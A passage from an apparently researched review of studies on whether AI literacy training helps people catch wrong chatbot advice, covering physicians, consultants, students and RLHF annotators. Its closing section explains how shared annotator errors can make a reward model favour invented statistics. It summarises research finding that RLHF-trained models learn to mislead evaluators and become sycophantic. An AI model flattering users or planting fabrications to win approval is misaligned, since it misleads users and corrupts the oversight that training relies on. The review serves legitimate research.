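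Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the team's registered plan in the AEA RCT Registry, explains the scoring. Participants listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. The most likely diagnosis earned at most two points, so most of the score depended on the reasoning around it.

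| Outcome | Sound advice in all six cases | Planted errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval in the preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Each physician answered up to six cases, but the preprint's intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 264 answers came from different physicians. The real uncertainty may therefore be somewhat greater, though intervals 50% wider would still exclude zero.

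These averages also understate what happened when the advice was wrong, because they include the three cases in which it was sound. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, the second group's score on the flawed cases (x) follows from its average:

(84.9 + x) / 2 = 73.3, so x ≈ 61.7

The same calculation for the top diagnosis also gives about 62%. Physicians named the right diagnosis about that often with flawed advice, compared with about nine times in ten with sound advice. The 62% is only an estimate, because the three flawed cases may have been harder or easier than the rest, and physicians who noticed an error may have begun to distrust sound advice too.

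Scores varied much more in the group that received planted errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7, as one would expect if some physicians noticed an error while others lost most of their marks because of it. Since some physicians never consulted the chatbot, the effect on those who did was presumably larger than the difference in average scores.

### No untrained physicians and no unaided ones

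Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, the trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but not how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have named the right diagnosis in only 30% of the flawed cases, which would mean the course helped a great deal. They might also have matched the trained physicians' 62%, or exceeded it if the course mainly taught physicians to rely on the chatbot.

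Because this trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether AI literacy training helped the physicians, who got most of the flawed cases right. The team's next trial has the same limitation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again recruited only AI-trained physicians and tested whether cues about the chatbot's accuracy helped them.

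The trial also had no physicians working without AI advice, so it can't separate the harm of flawed advice from the benefit of sound advice. The group with sound advice had a good answer available for every case. Some physicians who received flawed advice would probably have made the right diagnosis alone, but changed it because of the chatbot's recommendation. Others would have been wrong anyway and lacked the help the other group got. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as over-reliance in both situations, but the advice made the diagnosis worse only in the first.

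*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers 46 physicians gave to cases unaided and then with a language model. The 736 pairs of answers allow beneficial and harmful changes to be counted separately. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones nearly five to one. These figures imply that about 110 answers went from wrong to right and a little over 20 went from right to wrong, which is about 4% of the answers that were right to begin with.

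Asking physicians for an unaided answer first, though, may make a study find less over-reliance than there is in practice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI system's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

### Whether it matters that the bad advice came from AI

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that the effect it found resembles the ordinary influence of inaccurate information. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter will probably do worse too, and few people would call that automation bias.

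The trial can't rule this out, because all of the wrong suggestions came from the chatbot. To find out whether the source matters, researchers would have to show some physicians the same flawed text under a colleague's name. Diagnostic scores also can't show whether physicians skipped their own search for information, which would be automation bias, or searched properly and found the chatbot's case more convincing, which would not.

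*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones, which gives the reply some support. But a chatbot's assured prose might persuade people more than a colleague's hurried note would. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

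If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, patients are no safer, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whatever its source. But their reply affects what a course should teach. Learning how language models produce false statements may do little for a physician whose main difficulty is setting aside a plausible diagnosis after reading it. That physician might benefit more from knowing more medicine and from practice in looking for findings that don't fit a diagnosis, whether a person or a chatbot suggested it.

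Medical experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Since years of reading mammograms left so much of the effect in place, 20 hours of any course is unlikely to remove it.

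### When following the chatbot is usually right

Qazi's team had earlier run a trial of access to the same model, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the team's university, reports that the paper has since appeared in *Nature Health*. The participants had also completed 20 hours of training, including how to recognize when AI is wrong. The researchers gave them 75 minutes to work on up to six cases, and randomly assigned them to use either GPT-4o and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Of the 60 physicians recruited, 58 completed the study.

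Physicians who used the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (5.5 to 17.5), which puts its score at about 83%.

For physicians who would score 43% alone, it is sensible to follow a model that scores 83%, even though this will sometimes lead them to a wrong answer. Following the model looked much worse in the planted-error trial because the researchers had put serious errors into half of the recommendations. A hospital that trained its physicians to be more suspicious of everything the model produced could easily lose more correct diagnoses than it gained. To be of much use here, training has to make physicians better at telling the model's correct answers from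 its wrong ones.

Physicians may have room to improve by getting better at judging when to follow the model. They outperformed it in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A physician who could recognize such cases, and otherwise followed the model, would do better than either alone. But some of that 31% must be luck, since scores on a single case vary for many reasons. It is also much harder to recognize these cases at the time than to identify them afterwards.

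It is tempting to credit the training with the large benefit these physicians got from the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reads recent work as suggesting that language models may help more when physicians also receive AI literacy training. The obvious contrast is with Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, who gave American physicians access to GPT-4 without any such course. (Rodman, who co-wrote the reply to the planted-error trial, is one of the authors.)

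| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, no course | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi's team, 20-hour course | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |

Physicians gained two points from using a model without a course and almost 29 with one. But the physicians in Pakistan started more than 30 points lower than the Americans, so they had far more to gain, and even with a model's help they scored below the Americans who worked without one. The trials also used different cases and models. The trained physicians came somewhat closer to the score of the model alone, trailing it by 11.5 points instead of 16, but given all these differences, this is very weak evidence that the course was responsible.

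The course in Pakistan taught prompting as well as evaluation, so if it helped, it may have done so by improving physicians' prompting rather than their checking. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial of a chatbot built for collaboration, notes that poor prompting was one explanation for why physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues did worse than the model. In the planted-error trial, where physicians received ready-made recommendations, those given sound ones scored 84.9%, about the same as the model alone in the access trial. The cases may have differed, but the figures would fit with physicians losing much of a chatbot's benefit by asking it the wrong things. A course could fix that without making them better at noticing wrong answers.

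### Medical students after an introductory lecture

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun their clinical placements. Their training was much shorter, consisting of a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked the diagnoses again. They also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them.

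Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and did not change for the other 94. Students with the lowest initial scores gained most. This is probably partly because students who had ranked the diagnoses well had little room to improve, and some of those who had done badly would have done better on a second attempt anyway.

Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged group did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because students rated how much the chatbot had influenced them, not whether it was right. A student who changed a correct answer on the chatbot's advice and then called it influential was reporting accurately. The 26 harmful changes are better evidence that the lecture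 left some students open to bad advice. Like the trials in Pakistan, the pilot can't show whether the lecture helped, because every student attended it.

Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, instead asked final-year students to judge ten GPT-3.5 answers, five of them wrong, and to identify the earlier teaching that had enabled them to do it. The even split is a good way to measure how well students can tell right answers from wrong ones. But students' opinions about which teaching helped can't establish that it did, particularly if they are as poor at judging their own skills as the Malaysian students who took the Fresno test.

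### Trials that did have an untrained group

In one randomized trial, *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, the comparison group received no chatbot training. All of the doctors first completed a set of tasks without help. One group then had five minutes of training on ChatGPT and repeated the tasks with ChatGPT and a Chinese guideline on childhood asthma. The other group had five minutes of training in searching the medical literature and repeated the tasks with an ordinary internet search and the same guideline.

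This design can't isolate the effect of the training either, because only the doctors who learned to use ChatGPT had it available in the second round. If they did better, access to ChatGPT might explain all of the improvement. To measure the effect of the five minutes of training, the researchers would have needed an untrained group that also used ChatGPT.

Outside medicine, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn with a control group. The exercise raised scores on an AI literacy scale from 51.4 in the control group to 55.2. The gains were clearest for data literacy and for understanding AI concepts:

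| Part of the scale | Exercise | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data literacy | 5.51 | 4.41 | < 0.001 |
| Understanding AI concepts | 5.45 | 4.82 | < 0.001 |
| Detecting AI | 5.16 | 4.89 | 0.066 |
| Recognizing persuasion by AI | 5.53 | 5.42 | 0.381 |

The exercise thus improved participants' knowledge of AI more than their scores for recognizing how it was affecting them. This only loosely fits the prediction that knowledge will improve more than behaviour, because a literacy scale doesn't measure whether anyone catches a wrong answer.

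### A trial that could measure the benefit of training

Qazi's team already has most of what such a trial needs, including a course, a set of cases, planted errors and a scoring method. The team would still need to recruit physicians who have not taken the course and randomly assign half of them to take it. The others could take a course of the same length on another subject and get the AI course later, as the waiting-list groups in the English and Dutch trials did. Everyone would then diagnose the same cases, some with sound advice, some with flawed advice and some with none.

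The cases without advice would show whether the course had changed physicians' general diagnostic ability. The difference between the groups on flawed cases would show how much training reduced over-reliance, and the difference on sound cases would show whether it increased under-reliance. Researchers could also calculate d′ by recording whether each physician accepted or rejected each recommendation they read. To measure transfer, the planted errors should include kinds the course had not covered, and the test should come a few months after the course.

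The trial would have to be much larger than those so far. Suppose that untrained physicians get 50% of flawed cases right and trained ones 62%. The number of flawed cases needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is:

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.12² ≈ 264

With three flawed cases per physician, that means 88 physicians in each group, four times as many as in the planted-error trial, and more if answers by the same physician resemble one another. Detecting whether training lowered accuracy on the sound cases from 90% to 85% would take about 680 such cases per group, or 227 physicians with three each. Fewer physicians would be needed if each had more cases, and the study with 736 pairs of answers had 16 per physician.

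## Consultants and school students given short lessons on AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It had an untrained comparison group and more than 88 people in each group. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a second task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to use it. Performance could affect annual bonuses, and managers heard which consultants were in the top 20%.

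About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, from the first ideas to the press release. GPT-4 did this task well. The other 373 had to advise a fictional company on which of its three brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions and materials.

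| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (129 people) | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 (119) | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview (125) | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Most consultants could solve the case without AI, and access to GPT-4 made them less likely to solve it. It also made their recommendations more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation on how coherent and well supported it was, and they gave consultants who had used GPT-4 higher scores even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who read only the final text would therefore have found the error harder to notice.

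### What the overview taught

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the overview "prompt engineering", meaning writing instructions for a model, and say it consisted of videos and documents on effective use. BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), describes a session of about 30 minutes. Participants learned some good practices, saw them applied to a sample task, and then tried GPT-4 on the task they had just finished without it. Those about to do the brand case also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve business problems. They saw an example of it failing at reasoning and were advised not to rely on it heavily for such tasks.

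So the consultants in the third group had a warning about roughly the kind of failure they were about to meet, and they still did worse than the group without the overview. That difference is not reliable, though. The paper's tests give p-values between 0.08 and 0.10, and a simple interval for the difference in percentage points just includes zero:

(70.6 − 60.0) ± 1.96 × √(70.6 × 29.4 / 119 + 60.0 × 40.0 / 125) = 10.6 ± 11.9

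The overview may therefore have done no harm, but the interval excludes any improvement of more than about one percentage point. This makes the experiment much more informative than most of the medical trials that found no significant difference, at least for this one case.

Sixty percent of the third group gave the right answer, so many of them must have overruled GPT-4 or pressed it until it gave a better answer. Candelon and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that even participants who had been warned did not challenge GPT-4's output.

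They also wonder whether the overview made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The times in the table fit that idea. Consultants with the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.02, and lower after adjusting for how fast people had worked on the first task). But people who have just practised with a tool may also work faster with it. Either way, the consultants with the overview had less time for the interview notes.

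### Using a model well and checking it

The same overview helped the consultants who were designing shoes. Their work scored 5.86 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.68 for consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview and 4.38 for those without AI. The 0.18-point difference between the two GPT-4 groups is small but statistically significant (p < 0.05) in all of the paper's main analyses.

One reason for the contrast may be that good use and good checking sometimes require opposite habits. On the shoe tasks, consultants who changed GPT-4's draft tended to make it worse. Candelon and colleagues found that a submission fell by about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% it departed from the draft. Anyone who learned to use GPT-4 well for this work would have learned to leave most of the draft alone, but a consultant who did the same in the brand case submitted a wrong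 answer.

To check the brand recommendation, consultants had to read the interviews and compare them with GPT-4's conclusion. They could also have used better prompts to get GPT-4 to think the problem through more carefully. The overview could have helped them do either, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

Employers can't assume that a course in using AI will teach staff to check its output, even if the course mentions that AI makes mistakes. The experiment didn't test a course devoted to checking. It also can't show whether the overview made anyone reject good advice, because it used only one case, and GPT-4's first answer to that case was always meant to be wrong. Current models might well solve the case, but the experiment still shows how people behave when their model gets something wrong.

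### A four-minute text for students in Estonia

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school both right and wrong advice. Half of them, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. This took them 4.3 minutes on average. The others read only the general introduction, which took them 0.9 minutes.

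All the students then worked through eight mathematical puzzles from a competition for students about four years younger. Each puzzle came with a real answer from ChatGPT, including its working. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who rejected it chose from four other options. None of the students knew that the study was about reliance on AI.

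Here the hit rate is 100% minus over-reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals under-reliance. The last two rows come from applying the earlier formulas to the group averages.

| | Read about AI (19 students) | Control (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c (response bias) | 0.15 | 0.51 |

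For the students who read about AI, the calculation is:

d′ = z(0.513) − z(0.368) = 0.033 + 0.336 ≈ 0.37

And for the control group:

d′ = z(0.441) − z(0.191) = −0.148 + 0.874 ≈ 0.73

Taken at face value, the text made students readier to reject ChatGPT's answers and only half as good at telling which ones deserved it.

With 36 students, though, the fall in d′ could easily be due to chance. Even if all 288 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.25 to 0.96. Researchers also normally calculate d′ for each person, so values based on group averages are rough.

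The rise in under-reliance is better established than the fall in discrimination. Its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 33 percentage points (p = 0.025), so the text probably led students to reject more good answers. The text's effect on over-reliance is unclear, because that interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The paper's title is therefore too definite. The researchers would have needed about 130 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of ten points.

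Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But the figures don't rule out that explanation. If discrimination had stayed at 0.73 and students had only become more willing to reject answers, a false-alarm rate of 36.8% would have corresponded to about 35% over-reliance. That would be a fall of 21 points, which is within the interval.

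The researchers excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text. This should, if anything, have favoured the text, because the rule could only affect the taught group and so screened that group alone for some patience.

### Why the students accepted wrong answers

One puzzle was to rank five objects by weight, and ChatGPT's working gave one of them a weight of −200 grams. Nineteen of the 36 students accepted ChatGPT's answer. They could have seen that a negative weight was impossible by reading the working and thinking about it, without knowing anything about language models.

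Puppart and Aru blame fast thinking for students' acceptance of wrong answers. Students who took longer over their first decision on the wrong answers did accept fewer of them (correlation −0.41), but students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of those (0.35). Slower students seem to have rejected more answers of both kinds, so telling people to slow down might not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

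The students also often failed to find the right answer after spotting a wrong one. They rejected wrong advice 69 times, and in 47 of those cases they chose another wrong answer. A lesson about AI can't teach students the mathematics they need to correct a wrong answer. The consultants were in a better position because most of them could have solved their case without help.

The students who read the longer text reported learning significantly more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not about its limitations, even though much of the text covered them. They may have known about the limitations already. If so, this would be evidence against the idea that such knowledge prevents over-reliance, since both groups accepted about half of the wrong answers.

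Other short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Chiang and Yin (2021), in which a brief caution that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated systems in such experiments differently from a real chatbot. Chiang and Yin's caution was also more specific and gave readers an idea of when to be careful.

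### A two-hour workshop with practice in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French researchers tested a longer lesson on younger students. The students, aged about 13 to 15, attended a two-hour workshop at their school. They learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, and discussed common problems in such answers as a class. Then they practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

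Two days later, the students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems that the workshop had not covered, using a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the students did not know that three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. A comparison group worked on the same problems without having taken the workshop.

| Result | Workshop (76 students) | Comparison (40) |
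|---|---|---|
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change is in follow-up questions, which workshop students asked about twice as often as comparison students (p < 0.001). The questions also seem to have helped, since workshop students who asked more of them scored about five points higher out of 20 on their final answers. The comparison group showed no such difference. This is only a correlation, and more able students may have asked more questions, but the pattern would make sense if the workshop had taught students what to ask.

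The evidence that students became more selective is weaker. They accepted fewer underspecified prompts (p = 0.022) and hardly fewer good ones, but the difference between these changes is not significant (p = 0.228). Clerc and colleagues also measured how well students told good prompts from poor ones, and found a d′ of 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the comparison group (p = 0.15). The Estonian values show the opposite pattern, but neither difference is reliable.

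Students' judgments of the chatbot's answers offer some further support. Both groups judged answers more accurately when the prompt was well specified, and the gap was larger among workshop students (p = 0.012). The researchers interpreted this larger gap as a sign that workshop students were better at evaluating answers.

The final scores rose by only about one point. The difference is significant on a rank-based test (p = 0.04), but a simple interval for the difference in averages runs from −0.2 to 2.4. Even with a chatbot and a workshop, students got little more than half the marks.

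### How far to trust the French result

The researchers could not assign students individually, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Differences between classes in ability or teaching may therefore explain part of the result, and the researchers did not compare the groups' ability in science beforehand. Their analysis accounted for similarity among each student's six answers but not for similarity between classmates, which probably makes the p-values too small.

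Absences could also have biased the comparison. Twenty-seven students, more than a fifth of those who took the workshop, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. Students in the workshop group had to attend twice to be counted, while those in the comparison group had to attend only once. If students who attend reliably at the end of the school year are also more diligent, this would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The researchers also excluded 19 students who did not finish all six problems.

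In both the practice and the test, students received a goal and a ready-made prompt and had to decide whether the prompt was good enough. The test came two days later and covered a different subject, so it measured transfer, but only to a similar task. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that students normally write their own prompts. They also say they did not test whether students could verify facts against other sources.

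This last limitation matters most for a comparison with the Estonian experiment. An underspecified prompt produces a vague or incomplete answer, which a student can often recognize by asking whether it addresses the problem. A false statement in a fluent answer is harder to catch, and the workshop may not have helped students do that. Much of the improvement was in how they used a chatbot rather than how they checked its claims, and the BCG overview also improved how consultants used AI.

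The French study does strongly support the prediction that self-reports track skill poorly. Students' answers to a questionnaire about their views of AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, had a correlation of 0.01 with their final scores. With 116 students, the confidence interval extends only to about ±0.19. Their answers to a questionnaire on how they monitor their own thinking had a similarly weak correlation with their scores, 0.04.

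### A role-play lesson and requests for money

LLMimic, the role-playing exercise in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, raised AI literacy scores and was also meant to make people harder for AI to persuade. For about 15 minutes, participants played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, and chose which of two responses people would prefer. They received feedback after each choice, and some of the examples involved emotional appeals and other persuasive techniques. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

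Each of the 274 American adults then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money without a good reason, and one recommended hotels while promoting a particular choice.

| Share who did what the chatbot wanted | Exercise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the charity | 69.2% | 75.9% |
| Paid the chatbot with no good reason | 26.2% | 32.4% |
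| Chose the promoted hotel | 44.7% | 60.0% |
| All three | 48.2% | 59.4% |

The overall reduction is only just significant (p = 0.045 after adjustment for participants' background), and none of the three separate differences is significant. Participants also didn't pay with real money, so they may have been more generous or more careless than they would be with their own.

The exercise reduced donations to a genuine charity by about as much as it reduced payments to a swindler. The researchers accept that it seems to build general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. For example, among people who paid, those who had done the exercise gave more to the charity and less to the swindler. But only 11 people in each group paid the swindler. As with the Estonian text, the safest reading is that people became somewhat more willing to refuse.

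The results fit the prediction that knowledge will rise more than behaviour. The exercise raised AI literacy scores by about 0.58 standard deviations. Converting the effect on persuasion to the same scale gives about half of that:

0.54 × √3 / π ≈ 0.30

The 0.54 figure is the change in the log odds of being persuaded. The comparison is imperfect because participants rated their own literacy. Those ratings also had no detectable relationship with whether a person was persuaded, so the questionnaire didn't capture whatever made people more resistant. The examples of persuasive techniques may have mattered more than the explanation of how models learn.

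### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a one-sentence lesson on 252 students aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The students practised algebra on a computer with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message warning that Maddox could make mistakes and asking them to read his messages thoughtfully and think critically. The others saw a message that only asked them to read carefully. Each message appeared three times.

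Students warned that the hints might be wrong asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = 0.02). They did not make significantly fewer errors or spend significantly more time. The researchers suggest that the warned students may have asked for more hints to clarify advice they doubted, or because they had become less sure of themselves.

Maddox never actually made a mistake, because the researchers had written all his hints in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can change behaviour, but not that it helps anyone find an error.

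*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to chatbots provided by companies, hospitals and other organizations, and distinguishes three things that researchers often treat as the same. Scepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong. Verification means checking it against another source, which a person may try and fail to do. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision. By these definitions, asking Maddox for another hint may be a sign of scepticism, but it isn't verification, because the hint comes from the same source.

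The same scheme fits the Estonian students, many of whom rejected answers without being able to say what the right one was. This suggests that they were sceptical but didn't successfully verify the answers. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

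General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a randomized trial, found that the notice did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. An experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) lowered people's trust in AI as a source without reducing the influence of particular false statements it had produced, so people can evidently believe that AI is unreliable without doubting a  specific claim it makes.

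Some evidence on disclaimers is positive. Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. Puppart and Aru cite this work as showing that disclaimers reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues summarise it less favourably, saying that the measures sometimes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve people's ability to rely on the right answers. Some participants became more confident after relying on wrong answers.

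More specific information looks more promising. According to Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three different kinds of task (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). This is plausible, since a general warning gives people no reason to check one answer rather than another. But the BCG overview included a fairly specific warning, about business problem-solving, and it did not help. A warning may need to be specific enough to point people to the part of the answer that is wrong. In the brand case, a more specific warning might have been to check whether GPT-4 had taken the interviews into account.

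### Length, practice and outcome

| Lesson | Length | Practice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview for consultants | About 30 minutes | Using GPT-4 on one earlier task | No gain in correct answers, possibly a loss |
| Text for Estonian students | About 4 minutes | None | More right answers rejected, unclear effect on wrong ones |
| Workshop for French students | 2 hours | Judging answers and revising prompts in groups | More follow-up questions, fewer poor prompts accepted |
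| Role-play for American adults | About 15 minutes | Choosing outputs as a model in training | Less persuasion, for good and bad requests alike |
| Warning for Japanese students | One sentence, three times | None | More requests for hints |

The French workshop was the longest lesson, included the most practice and produced the most encouraging result. Practice may have made the difference, as the medical evidence would suggest, but the workshop also differed from the Estonian text in length, the age of the students, the task and what counted as success. It was also the only one of the five without individual random assignment.

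The consultants' experience suggests that the kind of practice matters too. They practised with GPT-4 on a task they had just completed, which taught them to operate it. If GPT-4 did well on that task, the exercise may even have encouraged them to rely on it, as training with a faultless aid may have done for the participants in Berlin. The French students instead practised looking for shortcomings in a prompt or an answer and then addressing them.

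Only the Estonian experiment, the smallest of the five, asked people to accept or reject a mixture of right and wrong answers, which is what checking AI output at work involves. The longest gap between a lesson and its test was two days, so none of these experiments shows whether a lesson still affects how people check a month later.

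## Annotators who judge model outputs

Annotators check AI output for a living, so they get far more practice than consultants or students who take a short lesson.

Developers usually train models on annotators' judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Annotators judge a set of outputs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, since asking people about every output would cost too much. The developer then adjusts the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

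Developers also turn human judgments into published scores. On ChatbotArena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Companies use such ratings to evaluate and advertise their models, although raters may spend only about a minute on each judgment.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer, and choose the right one 70% of the time. If their mistakes are random, right answers still win more often than they lose. Reward models commonly give two answers scores whose difference equals the log odds that people prefer the first:

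ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Right answers therefore still score higher, and training still pushes the model towards them.

Now suppose the wrong answer contains an invented statistic in 300 of the pairs. Annotators choose the wrong answer in all 300 and the right answer in the other 700. Their accuracy is again 70%, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with invented statistics. The model in training can then put one in every answer.

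Adding more annotators would help only if their mistakes were independent. If three annotators who were each right 70% of the time voted on each pair, their accuracy would rise to 78% with independent mistakes but stay at 70% if they all made the same ones. High agreement between annotators is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models more agreeable and less truthful.

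### Teaching evaluators to recognize GPT-3

An early attempt to train evaluators dealt with a different skill, telling machine-written text from human-written text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Without training, workers were right 58% of the time about texts from GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, about texts from its successor, GPT-3.

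The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new workers. The machine-written texts all came from GPT-3. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes and to ignore grammar, spelling and style. Another group practised on three examples and saw the answer and an explanation after each. The third group did the same with pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-3. The last two columns below are averages over the three kinds of text.

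| Training | Correct judgments | GPT-3 texts recognized | Judgments marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| Paired examples | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Only the group shown single examples did significantly better than untrained workers overall, and its gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The examples seem to have improved discrimination a little. Workers who saw them recognized 50% of the GPT-3 texts, compared with 36% for untrained workers, while the share of human texts they mistook for GPT-3's rose only from about 36% to 39%. This gives a d′ of roughly 0.3, compared with about 0 without training. Their confidence rose by 15 percentage points but their accuracy by only five, which fits the prediction that confidence will track skill poorly.

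Annotators gain little from learning to recognize machine writing, because they usually know that a model wrote what they are judging. Knowing who wrote a statement also doesn't establish whether it is true. The more relevant result is that training shifted attention from form to content. Among untrained workers, 47% of the reasons given for their judgments concerned form, such as grammar or style, and 25% concerned content. After training with examples, the figures were 33% and 50%. Fluent models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so annotators need to attend to content to find the models' errors, though doing so made these workers little more accurate.

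Clark and colleagues thought that longer training of qualified evaluators might work better. They cite an earlier study in which trained evaluators recognized GPT-2 text 71% of the time. That study used different texts and people, so its result is only loosely comparable to their own 58%.

### When a model learns what people approve

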